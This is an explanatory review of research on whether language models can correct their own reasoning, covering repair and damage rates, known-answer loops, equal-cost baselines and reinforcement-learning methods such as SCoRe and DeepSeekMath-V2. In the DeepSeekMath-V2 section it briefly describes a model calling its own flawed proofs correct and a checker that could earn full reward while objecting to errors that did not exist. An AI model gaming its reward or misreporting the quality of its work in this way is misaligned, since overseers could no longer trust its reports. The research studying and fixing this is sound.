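# When AI self-critique fails and outside critique is needed

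## What self-critique is and when it can raise accuracy

In self-critique, a language model looks for errors in its own work. People use it on code, essays and mathematical problems, where a second look seems an easy way to catch mistakes. Whether it raises accuracy depends on how many wrong answers the model corrects and how many right answers it makes wrong, which a single score doesn't show.

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and the number of tokens is a common measure of how much computing an answer took. Each message in a conversation, whether from the user or the model, is a turn, and the model reads all the earlier turns, including its own, before writing its next one. Models do better on multi-step problems when they write out the steps before the answer. These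 steps form a chain of reasoning, which a critic can check along with the answer.

### One problem through answer, critique and revision

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) includes full transcripts of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of that time, solving school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Christina invites 16 friends to a party and buys gift bags at $2 each. She needs 0.75 bags per invited guest because a quarter of the guests will not come, so the right answer is 12 bags, or $24. GPT-3.5 subtracted the four absent friends, then also multiplied the remaining 12 by 0.75, and got 9 bags and $18. When told in a second message to review its answer and find problems with it, the model said it had made a mistake and recalculated, getting 12 bags and $24. When asked in a third message for an improved answer, it repeated the $24.

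The outcome was good, but GPT-3.5's critique misidentified the error. It faulted the figure of 0.75 bags per invited guest, which comes straight from the problem. The actual error was accounting for the absent guests twice.

On another problem, the same two messages led GPT-3.5 to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Terry eats two yogurts a day, yogurts cost $5 for four, and the problem is to find how much he spends in 30 days. GPT-3.5 first answered $75, which is correct. After it was asked to find problems, it still used the correct figure of $2.50 a day but multiplied it by 15 instead of 30, and changed its answer to $37.50.

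### Where the criticism comes from

In both problems, the model could rely only on its own judgement. Huang and colleagues use the term intrinsic self-correction for a model revising its answer with no new information from outside. External feedback is any information about an answer that does not come from the model that wrote it, such as a test result, a retrieved document or a comment. External critique is external feedback that states an objection and a reason for it, so a bare notice that a program failed its test is feedback but not critique.

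*Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes a tool that supplies the fuller kind of critique. An automatic checker reads the mathematical claims in a chain of reasoning as the model writes them. When a claim is false, the checker interrupts and adds a note identifying the faulty line and the mismatch, for example that the left-hand side is -0.193147 while the right-hand side is 0.140186. The model still has to find the correct derivation itself. External critique from a different language model is called cross-model critique.

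The literature defines self-correction more loosely than this. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang et al., 2024) counts any refinement of answers by language models at inference time, even with the help of tools. A claim that "self-correction works" may therefore be based on results from models that used a code interpreter.

Review by the same model in a fresh session is still self-critique. A new conversation removes the earlier turns, so the model reviews the work as if someone else had written it, but any gaps left by its training remain. Song (2026) tested this in *Cross-Context Review* with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces of code and prose, each with five planted errors. The fresh session scored 28.6 percent on a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of objections that were correct. A single review in the original session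 scored 27.1 percent, too close to the fresh session to tell apart, and a second review in the original session scored 21.7 percent. Even the fresh session found only about 27 percent of the planted errors.

### Detection, location and repair

Correcting an answer takes three steps: noticing that something is wrong (detection), finding the error (location) and fixing it (repair). In the gift-bag problem, GPT-3.5 detected and repaired its mistake but got the location wrong. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, measured detection and repair separately on harder school arithmetic with three older models. GPT-3.5 recognised 82 percent of its wrong answers as wrong but repaired only 27 percent. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10 percent and repaired 29 percent. A model can repair more answers than it detects as wrong because, when asked to check its work, it often solves the problem again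 and sometimes gets it right. Li tested revision only on wrong answers, so these figures don't show how often revision damages correct ones.

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) attribute the weakness of self-critique to models' difficulty finding errors. They asked five models to identify the first wrong step in a chain of reasoning or report that there was none, and the best, GPT-4, was right 53 percent of the time. When given the error's location, PaLM 2 corrected 18 to 44 percent of its wrong answers, depending on the task. Models still have difficulty locating errors when they can see a correct solution, according to *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025).

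### The accuracy rule

Let p be the share of answers that are right before revision. The repair rate r is the share of wrong answers that revision makes right, and the damage rate d is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. After revision the right answers come from two groups. Some were right and survived, which gives p(1 − d). Others were wrong and became right, which gives (1 − p)r. So

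new accuracy = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)r.

Subtracting p leaves a change of (1 − p)r − pd, which is positive only if

r/d > p/(1 − p).

The right-hand side is the odds that an answer was right before revision. With 1,000 answers, p = 0.90 and r = 0.30, revision repairs 30 of the 100 wrong answers. If d = 0.02, it spoils 18 of the 900 right ones, and accuracy rises to 0.912. If d = 0.05, it spoils 45, and accuracy falls to 0.885. Revision breaks even at d = 1/30, or about 0.033.

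Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, stresses that this accounting is exact for any set of answers scored by the same standard before and after revision. It does not predict r or d, which must be measured for each combination of model, task and instruction. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) had already split self-correction into the same two abilities, keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones.

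Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted how often open-weight models corrected wrong answers and how often they made correct answers wrong. Four of the cases follow, two on school arithmetic (the GSM8K test) and two on yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ).

| Model and test | p | r | d | r/d | p/(1 − p) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 1.8 | 0.2 | +25.5 |
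| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 11.5 | 3.9 | +6.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 14.6 | 6.1 | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 6.4 | 8.4 | −1.1 |

The two Llama models repaired the same share of their errors, and the larger one had less than a third of the smaller one's damage rate. Revision still hurt the larger one, which had 2,921 right answers to lose and only 349 wrong ones to gain. Olmo repaired a smaller share and came out ahead because it spoiled just 40 right answers out of 2,807. (A start of 17.4 percent on school arithmetic is poor, and some of the small Llama's gain may reflect a bad first attempt more than a good critique.)

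### Why accurate models need more discriminating critics

The more accurate a model already is, the higher the repair rate for its wrong answers must be, relative to the damage rate for its right ones, for critique to raise accuracy. At 75 percent accuracy the repair rate must be more than three times the damage rate, and at 95 percent more than nineteen times. At 99 percent, a critic that repairs 30 percent of errors must spoil fewer than one right answer in 330. Tyen and colleagues give an example from a puzzle about tracking shuffled objects, with a repair rate of about 44 percent and a damage rate of about 7 percent. Those rates would raise a model's accuracy from 50 percent to 68.6 percent, but would lower it from 99 percent to 92.8 percent.

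Solving the inequality for p shows that revision raises accuracy only while accuracy is below r/(r + d). In the example with r = 0.30 and d = 0.02, that limit is about 94 percent. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) applies the formula to repeated rounds on one question and finds that, if the two rates stay constant, the chance of a right answer converges to this same fraction, so extra rounds cannot raise it past that limit.

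Telling a model to be stricter does not make it better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because it may object more often to both. Zhang held the first answers of 11 models fixed on BoolQ and tested five instructions, ranging from strongly encouraging the model to keep its answer to strongly encouraging it to switch. All five lowered average accuracy, and the forceful requests to switch added more changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

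Models seem to tell right answers from wrong ones more easily when they can check them against explicit conditions. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked newer models to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause of a logical formula, a task where solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Revision changed at most 2.1 percent of all answers from right to wrong on this task, compared with up to 13.25 percent on general reasoning questions. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's accuracy on the formulas rose from 97 to 100 percent.

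### Comparing critique with its equal-cost baseline

Stav and colleagues found that revised answers improved on first answers, but their comparison doesn't show whether critique caused the gain. Revision also uses more calls to the model, and more calls alone can raise accuracy. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) counts seven calls for three rounds of Self-Refine, a well-known method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer. Those seven calls could instead produce seven independent attempts, with a majority vote selecting the most common answer. Critique is worth using only if it beats the equal-call baseline, which is the best result obtainable from the same number of calls without critique.

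Mirzaei made 36 such comparisons with small models on mathematics. No method reliably beat repeated sampling, and ten did reliably worse. In all ten, the model inspected its own output. To isolate the model's judgement in one comparison, Mirzaei sampled eight answers from the model and set the one it picked as best against the most common one. With the smallest model, the most common answer scored 8.0 points higher on one test and 11.3 points higher on the other. With the largest, at 7 billion parameters, the difference was no longer distinguishable from zero. These scores may not carry over to the best current models, which are far stronger, but the same method of comparison can be used on them.

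The number of model calls is a rough measure of compute. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), checking one problem took 44,761 output tokens on average, and one fresh attempt took 5,284. One check therefore uses as many tokens as about eight attempts, or about nineteen if input tokens are also counted.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that majority vote fails when many samples share the same misconception, and *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting makes small models less accurate on most hard science problems. In those cases, a single answer may be the stronger baseline. When voting is combined with revision, the accuracy rule applies only to the individual answers. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) points out that revision can cause a net loss of correct answers without lowering the accuracy of the vote.

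A fair test of self-critique also requires good instructions for the first answer. Kamoi and colleagues found studies that gave the model weak or even wrong instructions for its first answer and proper ones for the revision. This makes critique appear to cause improvements that a better first prompt would have produced.

### Loops that stop at the known answer

Some early experiments used the known correct answer, which researchers call an oracle, to decide when the model should stop revising. Right answers are never revised under this design, so the damage rate is zero and the formula becomes p + (1 − p)r, which cannot be lower than p. A program that guesses blindly among five options, never repeats a guess and stops when told it is right would get a perfect score without correcting anything by its own judgement.

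Reitich applies this point to the GPT-4 results of Huang and colleagues. On 200 arithmetic problems, the known-answer loop raised the number of right answers from 191 to 195, repairing four answers with no risk of spoiling any. When GPT-4 had to rely on its own judgement, the number fell from 191 to 183, so revision must have spoiled at least eight right answers. Unlike an answer key, tests that a programmer wrote beforehand will still be available when the model is at work.

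Anyone who wants to rely on a model to check its own work should therefore first measure r and d on the task at hand, comparing self-critique with a baseline that uses the same amount of compute, and without using an answer key to guide the critique. If self-critique falls short, they should find the cause and then choose a critic that does not share it. They then need to decide on the setting of the review, what counts as an error, how to make a correct objection change the answer, and how much weight to give each critic. The philosopher Helen Longino's conditions for effective criticism are a useful guide to these later decisions.

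## Testing whether a prompted model can correct its own reasoning

The repair and damage rates of self-critique have to be measured by experiment. Several experiments from 2023 and 2024 did this with prompted models, which receive written instructions to criticise their work but no extra training in doing so. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. Far stronger models have since replaced them, and developers now train models to reason at length before answering, so the scores below are out of date. Anyone running the same test today can still use the experiments' designs as a guide and learn from the mistakes in them.

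### The optimistic claims of 2023

Three papers from March 2023 argued for self-critique. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model criticise and rewrite its own answer for up to four rounds. The prompt included examples of feedback that identified a specific phrase or line and proposed a concrete change. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks. The largest gain was in dialogue, where GPT-4's revised reply beat its first one in 74.6 percent of comparisons.

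Arithmetic was the exception, with GPT-4's score on GSM8K rising only from 92.9 to 93.1 percent and that of ChatGPT, a version of GPT-3.5, from 74.8 to 75.0. Madaan and colleagues attribute the small gains to the models' difficulty detecting errors, noting that ChatGPT's feedback on 94 percent of the problems was that everything looked good. About a quarter of its answers were wrong, so it must have approved at least three-quarters of the wrong ones. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain grew to more than five points.

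In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) let a model attempt a task and told it whether it had failed. If it had, the model wrote a note on what went wrong and tried again with the note in its prompt. They reported gains of 22 points on household tasks in a text-based game and 20 points on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. On HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, GPT-4's score rose from 80 to 91 percent.

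On HotpotQA, a program detected failures by comparing each attempt with the known answer. On the programming tasks, the model wrote its own tests and ran its code against them. Shinn and colleagues tested the method with parts removed on 50 hard Rust problems. GPT-4 alone solved 60 percent, and with both tests and notes it solved 68 percent. With notes but no tests it solved 52 percent, because it could not identify programs that were already correct and kept editing them. The method also lowered accuracy when the tests were poor, from 80.1 to 77.1 percent on a second set of Python problems. In that set, 16.3 percent of the programs that passed the model's tests were wrong, compared with 1.4 percent on HumanEval.

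The third method was Recursive Criticism and Improvement, or RCI. Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023), in *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*, designed it mainly for operating web pages, but they also tried it on eight reasoning tests. GPT-3.5 improved on all eight, going from 77.95 to 85.43 percent on GSM8K. The revision loop ended as soon as the answer matched the known correct one. Kim and colleagues disclosed this and reported results without that check in an appendix. The GSM8K score then fell to 72.83 percent. The score on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge with five options per question, fell from 64.56 to 46.06 percent.

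Much of the evidence against self-critique was therefore already in the papers that recommended it.

### Running the loop with and without known answers

Huang and colleagues ran two versions of self-correction on three tests where Reflexion and RCI had shown large gains. In one version, the loop stopped once the model gave a correct answer. In the other, the model had to judge for itself whether to keep its answer. Each round had the same three steps as in the gift-bag problem: answer, review, new answer. The limit was two rounds. GPT-3.5 did all 1,319 GSM8K problems and 1,221 CommonSenseQA questions, while GPT-4 did a random 200 of each. Both models did 100 HotpotQA questions with no documents to consult.

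| Model and test | First answer | Known answers stop the loop | Own judgement, one round | Own judgement, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
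| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

Every score rose with the known answers, and none rose without them.

Both models revised with an answer key determining when to stop, but their gains on CommonSenseQA look weak compared with random guessing. Given two tries at each wrong answer, the blind guesser described earlier would find the right option half the time (1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2). That would lift GPT-3.5's score from 75.8 to 87.9 percent, barely below the 89.7 it reached by revising. Guessing would lift GPT-4's score from 82.0 to 91.0 percent, but GPT-4 reached only 85.5, so its revisions did worse than random guesses would have.

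The losses vary widely in size. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 changed about a quarter of its answers over two rounds and ended with about 16 fewer correct answers out of 1,319, so revision there was closer to useless than harmful. Its score on HotpotQA fell by one point, which represents a single question. On CommonSenseQA, however, its score halved in one round.

Huang and colleagues attribute the collapse to the test's design. Its wrong options are usually somewhat related to the question, so a model that has to find fault can argue for one of them. For example, GPT-3.5 was asked what would result from a fencing thrust with a sharp sword towards a person. It first chose "puncture wound", which was right. On review, it reasoned that swords in fencing matches are usually blunt, though the question had specified a sharp one, and switched to "competition".

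Asking a model to find problems suggests that there are some, so the wording might cause part of the loss in accuracy. To check, Huang and colleagues tried three instructions on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, including one that told the model its answer might be either correct or incorrect. The wording made a large difference to Llama 2's score on GSM8K, which fell from 62.0 percent to 43.5, 46.5 or 58.0 percent after one round, depending on the instruction. However, no instruction raised either model's accuracy on GSM8K or CommonSenseQA. A plain request to verify the answer and explain did the least harm to Llama 2 on GSM8K but the most on CommonSenseQA in the first round.

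Their more general explanation is that a good prompt already gets the best answer the model is likely to give. A request for criticism adds no information about the problem, and the extra text can lead the model away from the right answer.

### Unequal cost and weak first prompts

Huang and colleagues had two further criticisms of earlier work. One was that it lacked an equal-cost baseline. One round of self-critique takes three calls to the model and two rounds take five, yet the usual comparison was with a single answer. On GSM8K, a slightly earlier version of GPT-3.5 scored 76.7 percent with one answer and 82.5 percent with a vote over three. For the same number of calls, one round of self-critique had left GPT-3.5 just below its starting point. (The main target of this criticism was multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model criticise one another.)

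Huang and colleagues also objected that the first prompt was often weaker than the critique prompt. Their example is CommonGen-Hard, one of the seven tasks in *Self-Refine*, which requires the model to write a text using 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt never clearly told the model to use all of them, but the feedback prompt asked which words were missing. Madaan and colleagues had reported that ChatGPT's coverage of the words rose from 44 to 67 percent. When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a later version of ChatGPT, coverage rose from 53.0 to 61.1 percent. They then added a sentence to the first prompt asking for a paragraph that included all the words. With that change, the first attempt, which took a single call, covered 81.8 percent of the words, and the seven-call loop lowered coverage to 75.1 percent.

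Kamoi and colleagues found a stranger case in the same paper's dialogue task, which had the largest gain of any task in the study. The prompt for the first reply listed "not interesting" and "not very engaging" among the traits of a good reply, but the feedback prompt then scored replies for being interesting and engaging.

### Finding an error and fixing it

A fall in the final score doesn't show which part of correction failed. To separate the parts, Tyen and colleagues built a set of 2,186 chains of reasoning, all written by Google's PaLM 2, with the first wrong step marked in each. The chains came from five artificial tasks, including sorting words alphabetically and doing multi-step arithmetic. For four of the tasks, at least three people with no special expertise read each chain, and the errors were plain enough that they agreed almost perfectly on where the first one was. For the fifth,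 a program did most of the marking.

GPT-4's best overall score for locating errors was 53 percent, but its results depended heavily on the task and the method. When it reasoned about each step, it was right on 91 percent of the chains that tracked shuffled objects but only 10 percent of those in logical deduction. Its score on logical deduction was 68 percent when it gave only a yes or no for each step. The more a method made the models write about a chain, the less often they accepted chains that had no errors. Tyen and colleagues suggest that every extra call to the model adds another chance of a false alarm.

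To test repair, they gave PaLM 2 the location of the mistake that the human readers had marked. PaLM 2 wrote a different version of that step and completed the chain from there, which produced the repair rates of 18 to 44 percent mentioned earlier. When they repeated the procedure with a randomly chosen step as a control, the repair rate was 5 to 22 percent, so some repairs came from simply trying again. On logical deduction, 37 percent of wrong answers became right with the true location, compared with 22 percent with a random one. Using the true location also turned right answers wrong less often on four of the five tasks, and equally often on the other.

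Tyen and colleagues simulated critics of varying accuracy and found that on most tasks the repair rate exceeded the damage rate once the critic located about 60 to 70 percent of errors. GPT-4 located only 53 percent. Under the accuracy rule, a model that is right more than half the time would need an even better critic.

This experiment provides limited evidence about self-critique for two reasons. PaLM 2 wrote the chains, so it was the only model judging its own work; GPT-4 and the others were judging PaLM 2's. Most of the tasks also had only 45 chains with right answers, so a damage rate of 11 percent on one of those tasks means that five right answers were changed to wrong ones.

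### Comparing self-critique with a sound outside checker

Much of the early optimism about self-correction came from the idea that checking an answer is easier than finding one. This is true of programs for many problems in computer science, but Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, doubted that it was true of language models, because a model's success may depend less on how hard a problem is than on how closely the problem resembles its training text.

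GPT-4 attempted 100 problems of each of four kinds. The Game of 24 requires combining four numbers by basic arithmetic to make 24. Graph colouring requires assigning a limited set of colours to points so that no two linked points share a colour. Blocksworld requires finding a sequence of moves that rearranges a set of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with its terms disguised. GPT-4 proposed a solution, then judged and criticised it in a separate call. This repeated until GPT-4 accepted a solution or had made 15 attempts.

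For comparison, Stechly and colleagues replaced the judge with a sound checker, a program that accepts every valid solution and rejects every invalid one. Unlike an answer key, the checker needs only the rules of the puzzle, so it could also be used on problems that nobody has solved. In one version, the checker reported only that an answer was wrong, and in another it identified the first error. In the last version, GPT-4 received no feedback. It answered the same question from scratch up to 15 times, and the checker picked out a valid answer if there was one.

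| Problem | One answer | Self-critique | Checker reports "wrong" | Checker names first error | Fresh attempts with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

The main problem with self-critique was that GPT-4 rejected correct answers, including 96 percent of valid colourings and 97 percent of valid plans in Mystery Blocksworld. The loop therefore discarded good solutions and ended on worse ones. This problem is hard to see from overall accuracy. GPT-4 judged 72.4 percent of 500 proposed colourings correctly, but 382 of them were invalid, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 76.4 percent.

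Results on Blocksworld show that self-critique could work for these models. GPT-4 rejected only 15 percent of valid plans and accepted 19 percent of invalid ones, and its score rose from 40 to 55 percent with self-critique. A majority vote over 15 answers scored 42 percent. The comparison is not exactly even, since each round of self-critique takes two calls. Mystery Blocksworld has the same logical structure and is just as easy for a program to check, yet self-critique solved none of its problems. This supports the doubt about familiar text, because only the vocabulary had changed.

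Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the criticism mattered little, and that most of the gain came from having many attempts and a reliable way to recognise a good one. Results on three of the four problems support this. On graph colouring, fresh attempts without any feedback did as well as the best feedback, and on the Game of 24 they overtook it, reaching 42 percent, when the limit rose to 25 attempts. The conclusion fits less well on Blocksworld, the one problem where GPT-4 was already fairly competent. Naming the first error there raised the score from 60 to 87 percent, while even 25 fresh attempts reached only 72 percent.

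### Tasks where self-critique has a better chance

Kamoi and colleagues surveyed work up to May 2024 and found no major study that showed a prompted model correcting itself on general tasks under fair conditions. They did find exceptions. The clearest is a task whose answer can be split into parts that the model can check one at a time, though few real tasks are like this. For example, if a model is asked to name some politicians born in New York, it can check each name on its list by answering where that person was born, which is an easier question than the original.

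Kamoi and colleagues also expect self-critique to work where a simple test settles whether the whole answer is right, as in the Game of 24 or writing sentences that must contain certain words, but the experiments above give reason for caution about both. Self-critique lowered GPT-4's score on the Game of 24, and it lowered word coverage on CommonGen-Hard once the first prompt was clear. When GPT-4 checked expressions that equal 24, it calculated 24 for 81.6 percent of them but accepted only 79.1 percent, so it sometimes did the sum correctly and rejected the answer anyway. A language model may be unreliable at a check that is trivial for a program, and in such cases the program should do the checking.

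Self-correction may also work for style and safety. Huang and colleagues limit their conclusion to reasoning and note that models can judge quite well whether a reply is inappropriate.

The survey's findings are much more favourable when reliable feedback comes from an outside source, such as a code interpreter or a search engine. Even then, a fair test lets the model use the same help for its first answer wherever possible. A study that allows searching only during revision measures the value of searching as well as that of correction, because a search could also have informed the first answer. This problem does not arise with an interpreter, which has nothing to run until the model has written some code.

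### A short test procedure

The following steps avoid the faults of the early experiments. They apply to a current model as much as to GPT-4.

1. Write the best first prompt you can. Put every requirement in it that the critique prompt will mention, and give the model any tool that could help with the first answer.
2. Withhold the known answers. The model should decide for itself whether to keep or change an answer, and grading should begin only when the loop has ended.
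3. Count the right answers that stayed right, the right ones that became wrong, the wrong ones that became right and the wrong ones that stayed wrong. These four counts give the repair and damage rates for the accuracy rule. The questions must be hard enough to produce errors: in the GPT-4 run on GSM8K, only nine of the 200 first answers were wrong, far too few for a dependable repair rate.
4. Match the cost. Compare a three-call round of critique with a majority vote over three answers, or match the number of tokens if the critiques are long.
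5. Try several critique prompts, including a neutral one that allows for the answer being right. Choose among them on one set of questions and measure the winner on another, or else a lucky result may pass for a good prompt. Kamoi and colleagues ask for the same effort from people who report that self-critique fails. They should use a strong critique prompt, and they should mention any tool that a real user would have had and the test left out.

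## What training models to reason has changed

The main method for training models to reason at length is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reasoning models trained this way often check a step or try another approach partway through an answer, so they may not share the failures of earlier models.

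A reasoning model can correct itself before it commits to an answer. It can also review a finished answer in a later message, as GPT-3.5 did with the gift bags. These abilities need separate tests because a model may be good at one and poor at the other.

### Training a model to revise its answer

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found two reasons why training a model on examples of corrected answers fails to teach it self-correction. First, the examples contain a fixed set of mistakes, and as training went on the model got better at correcting those but worse at correcting its own. Second, the model tended to write the best first answer it could and then leave it unchanged. When the examples included right answers that needed no change, the model's revisions no longer turned wrong answers right or right answers wrong.

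Ordinary reinforcement learning had the second problem too. A correct final answer earns the same reward whether the model fixed a mistake or made none, so the reward does not specifically favor learning self-correction.

Their own method, SCoRe, trains a model on fresh attempts of its own in two stages. In the first stage, the reward depends on the second answer, and a penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. In the second stage, both answers earn a reward, and the second also earns a bonus of

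α × (score of second answer − score of first answer),

where a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Fixing a mistake therefore adds α to the reward, spoiling a right answer subtracts α, and leaving an answer unchanged does neither.

Kumar and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 competition mathematics problems. Before the training, it got 263 right on its first try, and revision fixed 23 wrong answers but spoiled 79 right ones, lowering accuracy from 52.6 to 41.4 percent. After the training, it got 300 right on its first try, and revision fixed 29 wrong answers and spoiled 7 right ones, raising accuracy from 60.0 to 64.4 percent. The model had mainly learned to leave right answers alone. The share of right answers it spoiled fell from 30 to 2.3 percent, while the share of wrong answers it fixed rose only from about 10 to 14.5 percent.

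With SCoRe, revising answers also helped more than making extra independent attempts when the total number of solutions was the same. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote over independent attempts raised accuracy by 7.4 percent, while making 16 attempts and revising each once raised it by 10.5 percent. Kumar and colleagues trained for only one round of revision, and more rounds may not help. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), which uses a different correction method on two small Qwen3 models, reports that the first round brought most of the improvement and that later rounds added nothing or did slight harm.

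### Training a model to judge its own proofs

Rewarding correct final answers does not work for mathematical proofs, where the reasoning itself is the answer. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) asked a model to write a proof and assess it in the same response. The model tended to call the proof correct even when a separate checking model easily found flaws.

Shao and colleagues had trained the checking model on proofs that mathematicians had scored 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor errors and 0 for fatal ones. At first, its reward depended only on matching the mathematicians' score, so it could get the full reward even when it objected to errors that did not exist. They therefore trained a second model to check whether the objections were real and justified the score. After they added the second model's judgements to the reward, the average quality of the checking model's analyses,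 as scored by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

The proof-writing model then had to score and analyze its own proofs. The proof's quality counted for 0.76 of its reward and the accuracy of the self-analysis for 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate analysis earned 1. A worthless proof earned 0.24 if the model gave it a score of 0 and explained the errors properly, but nothing if the model gave it a score of 1. The model therefore earned more by admitting a flaw than by hiding it, and more still by fixing it.

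After this training, the model's proofs improved as it revised them over up to eight attempts. The proofs it scored highest were also much better than its average, though the checking model did the grading in both cases. For the hardest problems, one model wrote, checked and revised proofs until a proof passed all 64 checks or the search reached 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the final proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90.

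This is the strongest case for self-critique because the same model found and fixed the flaws without outside help at the time, though experts' scores had helped it earlier. Shao and colleagues compared revision with stopping after the first attempt, not with making an equal number of fresh attempts, so it remains uncertain how much the critiques themselves helped.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, entered in the 2026 Olympiad, that used a similar loop without a formal proof checker or any tools. Three versions of one model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, wrote proofs, and two of them each judged every proof eight times. The system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgements gave it full marks. Otherwise, the models used the critiques to revise the best proofs. The system scored 30 points out of 42, one above the gold-medal threshold.

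Moshkov and colleagues followed most of DeepSeekMath-V2's reward design but dropped the reward for self-analysis, so such a system does not need to assess its proof accurately in the same response. Separate calls assessed the proofs instead. They were fairly accurate, and their scores implied a total of about 32 points, two more than the official graders gave. The difference came entirely from Problems 3 and 6, which the official graders gave one point each. A separate jury of models also overrated these two proofs, which Moshkov and colleagues attribute to a blind spot that the models share.

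### Why a weak checker can be enough

*Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves, for a simplified kind of problem, that a checker can make many mistakes and still raise accuracy. (CoT stands for chain of thought, another name for a chain of reasoning.) The problem takes n steps, and as long as all accepted steps so far are right, the model proposes a right next step with probability μ. The same model then accepts or rejects the step, and after a rejection it tries again from the same point. It rejects a share e₋ of right steps and accepts a share e₊ of wrong ones. If it accepts any wrong step, the final answer is wrong.

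Without checking, the chance of a right answer is μⁿ. With checking, the chance that an accepted step is right becomes

μ(1 − e₋) / [μ(1 − e₋) + (1 − μ)e₊].

This is greater than μ whenever e₋ + e₊ is less than 1. The error rates of a checker that guesses at random add to 1, so any checker better than chance will help, given unlimited attempts. Suppose μ is 0.9, the problem takes ten steps, and the checker rejects 30 percent of right steps and accepts 40 percent of wrong ones. An accepted step is then right 94 percent of the time. The chance of a right answer rises from 35 to 54 percent, but the model has to propose about 15 steps on average instead of ten.

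This seems to conflict with the accuracy rule, under which a more accurate model needs a more discriminating critic. The results differ because of what happens after a rejection. Suppose a model with accuracy p replaces each rejected answer with a fresh one, which is again right with probability p. The repair rate is then (1 − e₊)p and the damage rate is e₋(1 − p). Putting these into the accuracy rule cancels the odds p/(1 − p) and leaves the same condition as before, e₋ + e₊ < 1. A more accurate model doesn't need a more discriminating critic here because, when a right answer is rejected, the model will probably get it right again.

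Real models fall short of this ideal because a model that gets a question wrong once is likely to get it wrong again. Yu and colleagues consider a case where each rejection suggests that the model handles that step badly, and the limit on wrongly rejecting correct steps is stricter in that case. Some checkers also fail the basic condition. In the experiment by Stechly and colleagues, GPT-4 rejected 96 percent of valid graph colourings, so to meet the condition it would have had to accept fewer than 4 percent of invalid ones.

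Yu and colleagues tested the theory on very small models (1 to 16 million parameters) trained to multiply numbers and solve Sudoku puzzles. Checking raised accuracy as long as the model did not reject too many correct steps. Reinforcement learning then improved accuracy on problems like those in training, but it did not make the models better at checking, since they rejected fewer correct steps but accepted more wrong ones. Yu and colleagues explain that a wrongly rejected step uses up one of a limited number of attempts, so training favours lenient checking. They have not shown that large language models also learn to be lenient, but it would fit the way those models check their work.

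### How often reasoning models correct themselves midway

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 complete attempts from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics tests. Another language model marked every line that gave a possible final answer, and human reviewers checked a sample of its marks and agreed with 94 percent of them. Kang and colleagues counted everything after the first such answer as reflection.

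More than 90 percent of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2 percent changed a wrong answer to a right one. Reflection used 16.8 to 47.8 percent of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

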